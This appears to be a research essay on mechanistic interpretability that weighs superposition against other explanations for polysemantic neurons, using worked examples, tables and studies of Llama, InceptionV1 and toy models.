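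The main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". The experiments used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the comparison in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top k, and set the others to their average activations. Let m be the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. Then

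faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with every unit averaged) / (m of the intact model − m with every unit averaged)

If m is 4 in the intact model, 0.5 with every unit set to its average and 3.65 with only the circuit left intact, faithfulness is 3.15/3.5, or 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but sets the circuit's units to their averages and leaves the rest intact. It should be close to 0, since a high value would mean that units outside the circuit can do the same job. A sparser basis needs fewer units to do well on both measures.

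About 200 neurons, a tiny share of Llama's total, gave nearly perfect results, which made neurons as sparse a basis as the directions learned by autoencoders. The count includes a neuron once for each token where it matters.

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders:

- **The wrong baseline.** Earlier studies used the coordinates of the update that the MLP layer adds to the residual stream, not its neurons. These coordinates have no privileged basis, and they needed circuits about 100 times larger than the neurons did.
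- **A noisy ranking.** Most studies estimated a unit's effect with integrated gradients, which averages the slope of m at several points as the unit's activation moves from one value to another. The average can be inaccurate in deep models. A newer method, RelP, holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for the current input and calculates one slope. With RelP, the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoders closed.

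The comparison is limited because the autoencoders learned their directions from layer outputs and the residual stream, not from the neuron space that Bricken and colleagues studied. RelP also improved the results for neurons more than for autoencoders, so the outcome depends on the ranking method as well as the units.

In a second task, the chat version of Llama answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, tracing found 257 important neurons. The team picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of the 50 questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead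 of its capital.

### Sparse circuits and shared neurons

A sparse circuit can consist entirely of polysemantic neurons. In the six-concept code, two neurons are enough to recognise a contract, but each also responds to two other concepts, which a test using only contracts would not reveal.

The result counts against the idea that each concept is spread thinly over most of a layer. That idea had some support in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published Neel Nanda's replication in another one-block model. Only 8% of the learned directions were well described by ten neurons or fewer, and the rest were spread over many. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons may let newer models represent more features while remaining sparse, but they did not test this.

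Some neurons in the agreement circuits seem to have unrelated meanings. According to its automatic descriptions, one fires positively on "There" and "Here" and negatively on the letter "G" in connection with train stations. Another is described as firing positively on scholars' names and negatively on words associated with actions. When the team read the texts, they found that this neuron fires positively at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural nouns and verbs in other languages. Both poles concern plurals, which is information that a circuit for subject-verb agreement needs. The "There" neuron may have a similar explanation, or it may serve two unrelated purposes. To find out, researchers would have to trace its role in texts about train stations as well, much as Tigges and colleagues did when they sorted neurons' firings into modes.

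## Other reasons why one neuron answers to two concepts

Superposition predicts that concepts will share neurons, but this can also happen without superposition. The models in which Bricken and colleagues let only one neuron fire at a time had no superposition, yet their neurons were still polysemantic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* requires stronger evidence of superposition than a shared neuron. The concepts' directions must overlap, and a stated method of reading the layer must recover more concepts than the layer has neurons. A list of the texts on which a neuron fires does not show that either condition is met.

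In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) doubts that language models would meet this standard. Linsefors expects models to squeeze extra features into the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not into the neuron space, because superposition in both places would cause too much interference. Correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. Linsefors also cites results from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components, which show fewer active components in the MLP layers than neurons. If this view is right, neurons that respond to unrelated concepts need an explanation other than superposition.

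### Directions that do not line up with neurons

Two concepts can share two neurons even though each could have had its own. Suppose contracts have the direction (1, 1) in a layer of two gated neurons, and regret has the direction (1, −1). Half the sum of the two activations then gives the strength of contracts, and half the difference gives the strength of regret:

| Present in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for contracts | Reading for regret |
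|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 fires equally for both concepts, so an observer would call it polysemantic. But the two concepts' directions are perpendicular, so each concept can be read exactly even when both are present. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls this a trivial scenario for polysemanticity.

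The directions don't have to be perpendicular. Solinsky and Pakhomov give three concepts the coordinates (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1). Some of these directions overlap, with a cosine similarity of up to about 0.5, but the three activations are still enough to solve for the three concepts' strengths exactly.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the mismatch arises because the architecture fixes the axes while training determines the feature directions. The paper's example is a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. The paper presents the mismatch as part of superposition, but the table above shows a mismatch even when there are enough neurons for all the features.

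The main objection is that the activation function encourages the model to align concepts with individual neurons. ReLU neurons also impose a stricter limit. Their activations are never negative, so if each concept only adds to them, no direction has a negative entry. Two such directions can't be perpendicular if they share a neuron, because that neuron makes their dot product positive. Directions such as (2, 1) and (1, 2) share neurons and still let each concept be read exactly, but they aren't perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Perpendicular directions that mix neurons are therefore easier to reconcile with gated neurons than with the ReLU neurons of InceptionV1 or Bricken and colleagues' one-block model.

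Under superposition, interference grows as a text activates more concepts, whereas a linear readout of rotated directions stays exact however many are active, because there are no more directions than neurons. In a large layer, an arbitrary rotation would also spread each concept over most of the neurons, which fits poorly with Arora and colleagues' finding that about 200 neurons account for subject-verb agreement in Llama.

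### Codes in which a concept has no direction of its own

Superposition and rotation both assume that the model represents each concept along a direction. A layer could instead represent a concept by the size of an activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for regret and 8 for contracts. Three ReLU neurons in a later layer can detect regret alone by computing

ReLU(a − 4) − 2 × ReLU(a − 5) + ReLU(a − 6)

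This expression equals 1 when a is 5, and 0 when a is 0 or 8. Multiplying an activation of 5 by 1.6 gives 8, which changes the concept represented from regret to contracts. Along a feature direction, the same scaling would only make the regret stronger. Researchers can look for such a code by rescaling a neuron's activation and checking whether the model's output switches to a different concept or only expresses the same one more or less strongly.

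A layer could also number the items it has memorised. Three neurons that act as binary digits can distinguish eight towns, numbered 0 to 7. The neuron for the first digit fires on towns 4 to 7, which may have nothing else in common. The code works only if one town is present at a time, because adding the codes for town 1 (0, 0, 1) and town 2 (0, 1, 0) gives the code for town 3 (0, 1, 1). In a large code of this kind, each neuron fires on about half of the items, whereas superposition depends on sparse firing.

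Proofs about how much a network can memorise often use numbering codes, but some of these need weights so precise that training is unlikely to find them. Both codes are alternatives to superposition, but they also save neurons, so a shortage of neurons could still be the reason a model used them.

### Accidents of training

Before training, a network's weights are random, so some concepts start with their largest weights on the same neuron. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied whether training keeps them there. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, their models had at least as many neurons as concepts, so each concept could have had a direction perpendicular to all the others. Some neurons still came to respond to more than one concept, because noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activations, can preserve the initial overlap.

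A small calculation shows how a sparsity penalty can do this. Suppose a concept starts with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on two neurons. At each step, the penalty reduces both weights by 0.1. Training then scales them up so that their squares again add up to 1, because the model must still reproduce the concept at full strength. After one step, the weights are 0.81 and 0.58. The reduction is a larger share of the smaller weight, so the gap keeps growing, and after 12 steps the weights are 1 and 0, which leaves only the first neuron representing the concept.

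If regret started with its largest weight on the same neuron, it would end up there too. Whether the two concepts can stay together depends on the signs of their weights. In a network that recovers concepts as ReLU(WᵀWx), like the toy model of superposition without its bias, two weights of 1 would make each concept look present whenever the other was, and training would push them apart. With weights of 1 and −1, the ReLU removes the interference as long as the two concepts don't occur together, so separating them would not reduce the loss.

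The number of such collisions depends on the network's width. If each of n concepts lands on one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs on the same neuron is

n(n − 1) / (2m)

For 1,000 concepts, this gives:

| Neurons | Expected pairs on the same neuron | Concepts that share their neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 63% |
| 4,000 | 125 | 22% |
| 16,000 | 31 | 6% |
| 500,000 | 1 | 0.2% |

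If the signs are random too, about half of these pairs have opposite signs and could persist through training. Doubling the width halves the expected number of collisions, but reducing it to one would take about 500 neurons per concept. If the ratio of neurons to concepts is fixed, the share of concepts that collide stays the same at any network size. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) likewise reports Lecomte and colleagues' result as a constant fraction of collisions, even with more neurons than concepts.

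In the toy model of superposition, concepts no longer have to share neurons once there are enough for all of them. Accidental sharing continues beyond that point and declines gradually. Researchers can test for this difference in small models, where they choose the number of concepts, but nobody knows how many concepts a language model has. Retraining a model from different random weights is a less decisive test. If the sharing is accidental, different pairs of concepts should share a neuron each time, but this may also happen under superposition, since many arrangements can work about equally well.

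Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings, although *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that they also observed it in trained models. Developers do not usually penalise activations when training language models, so the explanation applies to them only if noise or some other part of training has a similar effect.

### Growth from one concept to the next

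Cammarata argues that concepts on the same neuron are usually related through a series of small steps. During training, the neuron starts responding to something close to what it already detects, and then to something close to that. He calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a tree branch that sprouts smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

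*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, illustrates the idea with an image neuron. The neuron starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and spreads to other yellow things, to round things and to animals in flower fields, until it also fires on broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary.

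A chain of associations is easy to construct after the fact. If each concept has 20 neighbours, three steps can reach up to 8,000 concepts, so a plausible path between two of them is weak evidence that the neuron developed that way. Copies of the model saved during training provide a better test. If the neuron grew through such a chain, it should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", and researchers should be able to predict some of its later extensions from its earlier state. Superposition does not require these intermediate concepts. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow in this way and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

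### The cat-and-car neuron and the car-and-dog circuit

*Zoom In* introduced the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. Cammarata, who co-wrote the paper, now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. Leiphone reports that it also fires on the pointed faces of foxes, on flames and on the V-shaped jets of a fireboat, and that round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

This contradicts the argument in *Zoom In* that a detector for a shared shape would have produced that shape in feature visualization. According to Leiphone, Cammarata replies that the technique, which searches for the strongest activation, adds whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron needs them to activate, because the training images contain so many cats and dogs. His team constrained the search to follow the activations that real images produce, and also looked for the images that suppress the neuron most.

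The flames and water jets are good evidence for the V-shape explanation because they resemble neither cats nor cars. The explanation must also account for the cat legs that Olah and colleagues reported. If it is right, the neuron should not fire on a round-faced cat or a car with a rounded front.

Another circuit in *Zoom In* mattered more for the theory because it seemed to show superposition happening. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread over a set of dog neurons in the next. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found the circuit in 2019 and took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature across those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Recovering it requires a later neuron whose weights pick out the combination, but Cammarata now reports that no such neuron exists. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has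 published another.

According to Leiphone, his new explanation is that the dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. His team traced gradients through the circuit and removed connections to see what changed. The signal that something faces the camera goes to both the circuit that classifies cars and the one that classifies dogs. Dogs are much more common than cars in the training images, which would explain why feature visualization produced only dogs.

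The two explanations predict different responses to some images, if the original car feature covers cars seen from any side:

| Image | Dog neurons that also store cars | Neurons for objects facing the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Dog from the front | Fire | Fire |
| Car from the front | Fire | Fire |
| Car from the side | Fire | Silent |
| Dog from the side | Fire | Silent |
| Clock from the front | Silent | Fire |

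If Cammarata is right, the field lost its clearest example of superposition in a real network. Superposition could still occur elsewhere, and *Toy Models of Superposition* does not depend on this circuit because its results come from networks trained for that paper. The lack of a second example is also weak evidence against superposition unless researchers have searched for one. To do that, they would have to trace a concept into a set of shared neurons and out again, which is much more work than listing what a neuron fires on.

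### Retraining the image model with less room

Cammarata also changed how much room a network has. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer. He attributes this to weak tools and to architectural flaws that made the later layers "overflow". After he updated the architecture with later improvements, keeping the model's size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

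He then trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all broadly interpretable. Neurons in smaller versions responded to broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific cars. Superposition instead predicts that small models combine unrelated concepts.

Clear concepts are unusually easy to find in the last layer of an image classifier. InceptionV1 sorts images into 1,000 categories, and the last layer of the full-size model has 1,024 neurons, enough for one per category. The smaller versions are a harder test because they have fewer neurons. If Cammarata measured size in weights, which grow roughly with the square of the width (the number of neurons per layer), a 300-fold range in size corresponds to about a 17-fold range in width.

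In a more drastic experiment, which Leiphone describes, he cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so information cannot bypass it. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, combining the roles of ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two responded to circles.

This is stronger evidence against superposition as a general response to scarcity, but it may not be a fair test for rare concepts. The theory predicts sharing only when concepts are seldom active together, and most photographs contain curves and edges. When concepts were present most of the time in the toy model, the network represented only the most important ones. However, InceptionV1 applies each neuron at many positions in an image, and a curve at a particular angle is rarer at any single position than in the whole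 image. A similar constraint on a layer that represents rare concepts, such as individual dog breeds or named people, would test the theory more directly.

Lack of room also remains important in these experiments. If small models have one neuron for all cars and large models have several, lack of room determines how much each neuron covers. Cammarata disputes only that it makes networks combine unrelated things.

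*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), however, used sparse autoencoders to split some polysemantic neurons in the original model's early layers into parts with clearer meanings. It also found detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron covered. But according to Leiphone, Cammarata found that directions from an autoencoder responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

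The two findings can both be true, since one concerns selected directions and the other how broadly the directions respond. A missing curve detector doesn't require superposition either. If one neuron prefers curves at 0 degrees and another at 45, a direction between them will respond most to an angle in between. The split neurons are harder for Cammarata to explain, unless the parts are neighbouring branches of one neuron's growth.

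### Estimates for language models

For language models, Cammarata relies on what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He estimates from them that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, and he reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

The share of poles with one function depends on the layer's depth, on whether, for example, the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing, and on how a researcher sets the cut-off for weak activations. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on a few tokens and is usually near 0.1. A cut-off at half the maximum keeps only activations above 5, while keeping the top 5% of activations could include values of 0.2. Cammarata opposes applying one standard to every neuron. He had removed the overall estimate from the essay, but restored it because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

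The roughly 7% of poles that he describes as having two related jobs are central to his argument, because superposition would more often join unrelated ones. But he and his colleagues judged which jobs were related, and someone who expects neurons to grow by small steps may be quicker to see a connection. Researchers could check these judgments by mixing pairs of jobs from the same neuron with pairs drawn from different neurons, and asking people who don't know which are which to rate how closely each pair is related.

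Critics have mostly disputed the essay's conclusions about the future of interpretability. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. In the same summary, Cammarata acknowledges that some people have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

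That question matters for superposition, which concerns patterns across neurons. In the code with six concepts and four neurons, someone could describe each neuron perfectly and still not know that neurons 1 and 2 together represent "contracts". Tigges and colleagues partly address this by tracing the circuits around each neuron. testingthewaters says nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the methods work on those labs' unpublished architectures, but thinks it fairly reasonable to expect at least some of the methods to transfer.

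### Categories built from earlier categories

Pichat and colleagues propose that a neuron combines several categories from neurons in the preceding layer. They describe the neuron as a "categorical vector space" whose axes are these sub-categories. The axes are not perpendicular, so the sub-categories can overlap. The neuron is most useful to the model in a "critical" zone where the sub-categories intersect, and its responses are also more uniform there. Pichat and colleagues call the way a neuron singles out this zone "intra-neuronal attention", which is separate from a transformer's attention layers.

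The formula for a neuron shows how this could work. Leaving aside the rescaling of the stream, an earlier neuron i with activation aᵢ adds aᵢ · w_out,i to the residual stream. It therefore contributes

aᵢ × (w_out,i · w_in)

to a later neuron's sum. The dot product is a fixed number, which acts as the weight of the connection between the two neurons. Suppose three earlier neurons detect legal terms, first-person statements and failures to do something. Each has an activation of 1 when its category is present, each connection has a weight of 1, and the later neuron computes ReLU(sum − 0.5):

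| Text | Earlier neurons that fire | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Legal terms | 0.5 |
| Diary entry about a holiday | First-person statements | 0.5 |
| Letter regretting a missed birthday | First-person statements, failures | 1.5 |
| Letter apologising for a breach of contract | All three | 2.5 |

This neuron responds to contracts, holidays and regret across its full range of activation. Its strongest activations all occur on text about people apologising for a broken contract, a single narrow concept.

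The example suggests a way to distinguish this theory from superposition. If contracts and regret share a neuron through superposition, interference is worst in texts that contain both, whereas a neuron that exists to detect their intersection is most useful in those texts. Researchers could ablate the neuron on contracts, on expressions of regret and on texts with both. A much larger loss of accuracy on the mixed texts would support Pichat and colleagues. Researchers could also remove one earlier neuron and check whether the later one stops responding to the corresponding sub-category but still responds to the others.

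The theory gives an incomplete account of where a neuron's input comes from. A transformer's neuron takes input from the whole residual stream, which contains updates from every earlier layer and from attention, so the preceding MLP layer supplies only part of it. The theory also describes how a neuron computes its activation without explaining why training produced those connections. A neuron in superposition also gets its mixture of concepts from earlier components, so to replace scarcity as the explanation, the theory needs to show that the mixture serves a purpose the model could not have achieved with separate neurons.

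### What each cause predicts

Several of these causes could operate in one model, or even in one neuron. Two concepts might land on the same neuron by accident, for example, and the neuron might then grow outwards from both. The predictions below are for each cause acting alone:

| Cause | Which concepts share a neuron | With more neurons | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Concepts that rarely occur together, whether related or not | Sharing is no longer necessary once every concept can have its own neuron | The layer holds more recoverable concepts than neurons, and errors increase when many are present |
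| Rotated directions | Any concepts | Sharing can continue | A linear readout recovers every concept, however many are present |
| Activation sizes as a code | Concepts that do not occur together | Sharing becomes less useful | Rescaling an activation changes which concept the model detects |
| Numbering | Items that do not occur together | Sharing becomes less useful | Adding the codes for two items can give the code for a third |
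| Accident of training | Random pairs, which change when the model is retrained | Sharing falls in proportion to width | Sharing continues even when neurons outnumber concepts |
| Recursive generalization | Concepts linked by a chain of small steps | Neurons become more specific | Earlier copies of the model respond to the intermediate concepts first |
| Combined sub-categories | Parts of a narrower concept | No clear prediction | Ablation does most damage where the sub-categories occur together |

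## Whether the sharing is adaptive

Suppose contracts and regret do share a neuron for want of room. The fifth premise adds that the sharing adapts to need, and "adaptive" can mean at least three things. Training might give each concept an amount of room that depends on how useful and how rare it is. A trained model might use a neuron differently from one text to the next. Or the choice of which concepts share might follow a pattern instead of chance. Each meaning calls for its own evidence:

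| Meaning of "adaptive" | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Room depends on usefulness and rarity | A concept gets more room when researchers make it more important in training |
| A neuron's role depends on context | The same activation has a different effect when only the surrounding text changes |
| The pairings are orderly | The same concepts share in separately trained models, or a rule predicts which ones will |

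### Measuring a concept's share of the room

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a concept as the fraction of a dimension that it takes up. If Wᵢ is the direction vector of concept i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator runs over all the concepts, including i itself. A concept that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1, and every overlap lowers its capacity. The capacities can add up to no more than the number of dimensions.

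In the code that stores contracts as positive numbers and regret as negative ones, the two vectors are 1 and −1. The capacity of contracts is

C = (1 × 1)² / ((1 × 1)² + (1 × −1)²) = 1/2

and regret also gets 1/2, so they divide the single dimension equally. If training doubled the length of the vector for contracts, contracts would have 16/20, or 0.8, and regret 0.2. In the code with six concepts and four neurons, each concept has a capacity of 1/2. The total is 3, so that code leaves a quarter of the available room unused.

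Capacity measures superposition rather than polysemanticity, because it depends only on the dot products between concept vectors, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. For example, if contracts is represented by the vector (1, 1) and regret by (1, −1), each concept has a capacity of 1, even though both neurons respond to both concepts.

### How training should divide the room

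If moving a little capacity from one concept to another would lower the loss, the capacity was not divided in the best way. So at the best division, a little extra capacity would lower the loss equally for every concept that shares. Scherlis and colleagues point out two exceptions. A concept can be so important that extra capacity would still lower the loss more for it than for the others when it already has a full dimension, or so unimportant that even its first bit of capacity would lower the loss more if given to another concept.

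Sharing also requires diminishing returns, where each addition to a concept's capacity helps less than the one before. With increasing returns, the concept that already has more capacity benefits most from the next addition, so it ends up with a whole dimension and the other gets none.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a small network whose neurons square their inputs. The network must compute a weighted sum of the squares of many concepts' strengths, with too few neurons to give each concept its own. Let vᵢ be the weight, or importance, of concept i. The best capacity is

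Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. The number λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. The number k is the kurtosis of the concepts' strengths, which is high when a concept is usually absent and occasionally strong. For a concept that is active with probability p, and then equally likely to be +c or −c, k is 1/p. The formula applies when k is above 3. Otherwise the most important concepts get a neuron's worth of room each and the model ignores the rest.

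With two neurons and four concepts, the formula gives these capacities:

| Importance | Active 50% of the time | Active 10% of the time | Active 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The most important concept never shares a dimension. As all four concepts become rarer, more of them share the remaining dimension, in unequal parts. A similar pattern appeared in networks with other activation functions that Scherlis and colleagues trained, and in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. So in small networks, training allocates space according to how useful and how rare each concept is.

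Scherlis and colleagues assumed that the concepts occur independently of one another, so their result doesn't show which of two equally important concepts a third should share space with.

Researchers can't simply compute these capacities for a language model, because the denominator needs the direction of every concept in the layer, and a missing one makes the others' capacities look too large. It would be more practical to train two copies of a small model, one on text with ten times as many apologies, and compare how much the direction for regret overlaps with the same set of other directions in each. If models give more capacity to more useful concepts, the overlap should be smaller in the copy trained on more apologies.

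### Why wider models have lower loss

In a larger study, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) linked superposition to the way language models improve with size. They started from a version of the toy model in which some concepts are more common than others. They compared weak superposition, where the model represents only the most common concepts, with strong superposition, where it represents all of them and lets them overlap.

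Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the ignored concepts, so it depends on how quickly concept frequency falls with rank. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i^1.2, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^0.2, where m is the number of dimensions, so doubling m reduces the loss by about 13%. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. The squared overlap between two directions is typically about 1/m, so doubling m halves the loss for a wide range of frequency distributions.

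In the strongly superposed toy models, the most common concepts had longer vectors and smaller overlaps, which fits the idea that training gives common concepts more room. But Liu and colleagues could also switch models between weak and strong superposition by adjusting weight decay, without changing the data. Weight decay is a training setting that normally shrinks the weights a little at every step. The amount of sharing therefore depended on the training procedure as well as on what the model needed to represent.

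They examined real models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a concept and took its direction from the unembedding matrix, which has to fit more than 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent, so doubling the width reduces that part to about 53% of its previous value.

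These measurements concern the residual stream at the end of the model, where tokens outnumber dimensions by design. They don't involve the neuron space of any MLP layer, so they cannot show that contracts and regret share a neuron because space is limited. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that the measurements do not identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network. Liu and colleagues themselves expect some of the loss to come from processing in the layers. They also cite an earlier model that predicts the same 1/m without superposition, by averaging the noise of many parts that do the same task.

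The match is also weak evidence of adaptation, because directions chosen at random in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m too. A model that placed its tokens without regard to their usefulness could show the same trend.

### Superposition in the stream but not among neurons

Linsefors, whose essay appeared on 27 November 2026, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neuron space. This applies only to models at or near full capacity, because a model with spare capacity does not need to compress in either place. If Linsefors is right, the fourth premise holds for language models in the residual stream but not among neurons, so the fifth has nothing to explain there. The argument rests on where models need compression, how much noise it causes, what correcting that noise would require, and a count of components.

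Models need compression much more in the residual stream than in the neurons of a single layer. All layers write to the same stream, and their neurons together can outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1. A single layer's neurons outnumber those dimensions by only a few to one, and their space has to hold only what that layer computes.

However, a layer with less need to share neurons may still have some need. This depends on how many neurons it has compared with how many functions would be useful for it to compute. Nobody knows the number of useful functions, and the ratio of neurons to stream dimensions doesn't indicate it.

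Superposition in the stream could also make some neurons respond to unrelated concepts, even if the layer has a separate neuron for each concept it computes. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input weights match the direction for contracts, the direction for regret overlaps with it by 0.1, and the neuron has a bias of −0.2. When regret has a strength of 1, the sum is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the neuron outputs 0. At a strength of 3, the sum is 0.3 − 0.2, so the neuron outputs 0.1, and an observer would record regret as a second, unrelated meaning.

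Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study unwanted connections of this kind in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They define an interference weight as a connection between two interpretable components that runs through the low-dimensional stream and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. To find examples, they trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether the effect helps.

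**Noise.** The mathematics behind this argument is in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), which Linsefors co-wrote. It considers T small circuits, each d neurons wide and several layers deep, squeezed into a network with D neurons per layer, where D is less than T × d. At most z circuits run at once. Leaving out a constant factor, the typical error in a circuit's result is

√(zT) × d/D

The formula includes the total number of circuits, not only the number running, because a circuit's weights stay in the network when the circuit is idle. Activity from the running circuits spills over into idle ones, and the next layer carries some of it back as noise. The largest errors therefore first appear in the second layer. A toy model with a single layer of neurons doesn't have these errors, so its success is weak evidence about how a model with 50 layers behaves.

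Keeping the error small on every input, and not just on average, limits the number of circuits to about D²/(z²d²). Giving each circuit its own neurons would allow D/d. Sharing therefore fits more circuits only if z² is smaller than D/d. With 4,000 neurons per layer and circuits four neurons wide, the figures are roughly these, again without constant and logarithmic factors:

| Circuits running at once | Circuits that fit with sharing | Circuits that fit without sharing |
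|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 32 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

Because of the noise, sharing helps only when very few circuits run at a time, so whether it helps a real model depends on how many run at once. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about a fifth of its neurons at every token. That figure does not give the number of circuits running, because one circuit may use many neurons.

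The best reply to the noise argument is that its calculation assumes circuits have unrelated weights and are assigned to neurons regardless of which circuits run together. Training could do better by putting circuits on the same neurons only if they never run at once. Turner and colleagues recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many connections between learned features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Those connections run through the residual stream, but the same principle applies to shared neurons, where an overlap causes no interference unless both concepts occur at once.

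The proof by Hänni and colleagues does not settle whether training finds such arrangements. One small network seemed to have learned to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes the network's advantage to training targets that accidentally mixed the inputs together. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. The study that reached the opposite conclusion used a fourth-power loss, so the training objective may matter as much as the shortage of neurons.

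A network can protect a concept from noise by representing it with several neurons and averaging them. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, each unit of a small circuit is represented by S neurons in the large network, and any two units from different circuits share at most one neuron. A single overlapping circuit can therefore change a unit's average by at most 1/S of that circuit's strength.

More copies make the sharing safer but leave less room for it. Each set of S neurons uses up S(S − 1)/2 pairs of neurons, and no other set may contain the same pair. With 1,000 neurons, this limits the number of sets as follows:

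| Neurons per concept | Largest disturbance from one overlap | Most concepts that can fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 499,500 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 49,950 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 11,100 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 1,007 |

At 32 neurons per concept, the layer holds hardly more concepts than it has neurons, so the protection cancels almost all the capacity gained by sharing. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a hand-built network of this type with the same limit. Its builders could not add copies without letting two circuits share more than one neuron.

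The middle rows support the opposite view. With ten neurons per concept, one overlap disturbs a concept's signal by only a tenth, and the layer could still hold 11 times as many concepts as neurons. A ReLU with a slightly negative bias also removes small errors without using extra resources. Error correction seems to require too many resources if dozens of overlapping concepts are often active together, but few if only one or two usually are.

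The last argument counts the components that a method called VPD finds in a model's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. It trains them so that as few as possible matter for any one input and so that removing the others, in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged. Linsefors notes that the MLP layers had fewer components in use than neurons. A layer that computed more functions than it has neurons should need more components than neurons.

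VPD could have found more. Braun and colleagues allowed each matrix more pieces than it has rows or columns so that the method could detect mechanisms that work on concepts in superposition. Earlier versions had detected such mechanisms in toy models.

The method could still count two functions as one. Suppose one piece reads contracts, (1, 0), and writes a vector w, and another reads regret, (0, 1), and writes the same w. Their sum reads (1, 1) and writes w, just like a neuron that responds to both concepts, so it also qualifies as a single piece. Braun and colleagues knew of this problem and added a penalty on pieces that matter too often, which makes the method more likely to split them, but they say they are not confident that this penalty is the best choice. The count also comes from one very small model. A piece that matters only for a rare concept could look unused on the text they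 examined.

The argument about noise seems to me the strongest of the four, because it explains why success in one-layer toy models might not carry over to deep ones.

 

### More facts than neurons

A layer can recall many facts by combining neurons that each have one clear meaning. Language models can therefore know far more facts than they have neurons without any neuron having to respond to unrelated concepts. This answers an obvious objection to Linsefors, that so many facts would have to share neurons.

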